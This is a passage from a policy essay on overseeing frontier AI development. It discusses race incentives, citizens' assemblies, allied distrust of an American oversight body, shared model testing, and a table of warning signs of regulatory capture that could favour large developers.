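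The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5, each country would do better by racing even if the other were certain to slow down, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, but officials in Washington and Beijing may disagree.

Whoever chooses the experts who brief the assembly could steer it, and members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to speak. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has argued that giving such assemblies the power to decide would require all other citizens to defer blindly to a few people they didn't choose. Those members would also fail Bovens's test, because nobody could vote them out.

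Ireland avoided this last problem by leaving the final decision to voters. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 two thirds of voters agreed. In 2024 voters rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly, although the government had changed the assembly's wording. An assembly on AI could recommend how much risk is acceptable, and Congress would have to respond publicly to the recommendation. The assembly would be too slow to review individual models.

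### Why other countries may refuse its verdicts

America's allies would have good reasons for the reluctance that Nguyen and colleagues predict. The body's funders would compete with the allies' own companies, and its supervising agency would answer to the same White House that cut off foreign users in June. The White House's secrecy about its AI framework makes this worse. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with early access.

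Foreign regulators relied heavily on the FAA's judgement until the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019. China then grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and the European Union did so one day before. European regulators carried out their own review and let the MAX fly again about two months after the FAA did.

ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, gets most of its money from fees on the companies that sell them. The U.S. Commerce Department supervised ICANN until 2016, when it gave up that role after years of objections from other governments. An American AI body with binding powers couldn't become independent in the same way, because the courts require a federal agency to stay in control.

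A more realistic aim is for other countries to accept the American body's evidence but make their own decisions. Britain's institute could repeat a test if the American body shared its method and the developer gave the institute access. Sharing would save everyone work, but each additional government that holds a secret test increases the risk of a leak.

### Signs of capture

Changes among the public members are one warning sign of capture. The way the body treats companies can provide others, but outsiders need figures published from the first year onward to see a trend. Each sign may have an innocent explanation, so the response should be to investigate, not to treat it as proof of capture.

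| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism disappears between draft and final findings, with no recorded repair | Saved drafts | The tester made an error |
| The largest developers see draft rules before anyone else | Meeting logs | Only they train the models in question |
| Small developers wait longer for decisions | Median review time by company size | They submit less complete files |
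| Government buyers require a clearance that open models can't get | Contracts and application rules | Testers are still working out how to assess open models |
| Large companies get warnings where small ones get fines | Penalty records | The breaches differ in seriousness |
| The body never reconsiders a clearance after an incident | Incident reports and petitions | The incidents had other causes |
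| Waivers and late reports become more common | A public log | Developers released unusually many models |

A rule can favour large developers even if it treats everyone identically. A review that costs each developer $2 million takes 0.02 percent of a $10 billion company's annual revenue, but 10 percent if the company's revenue is $20 million. The levy could pay for small developers' reviews, though the larger companies would then subsidise their competitors.

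A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model after release would exclude every open model, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. That may be justified for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but a body that applied the same rule to much weaker models would be protecting large developers' business more than the public.
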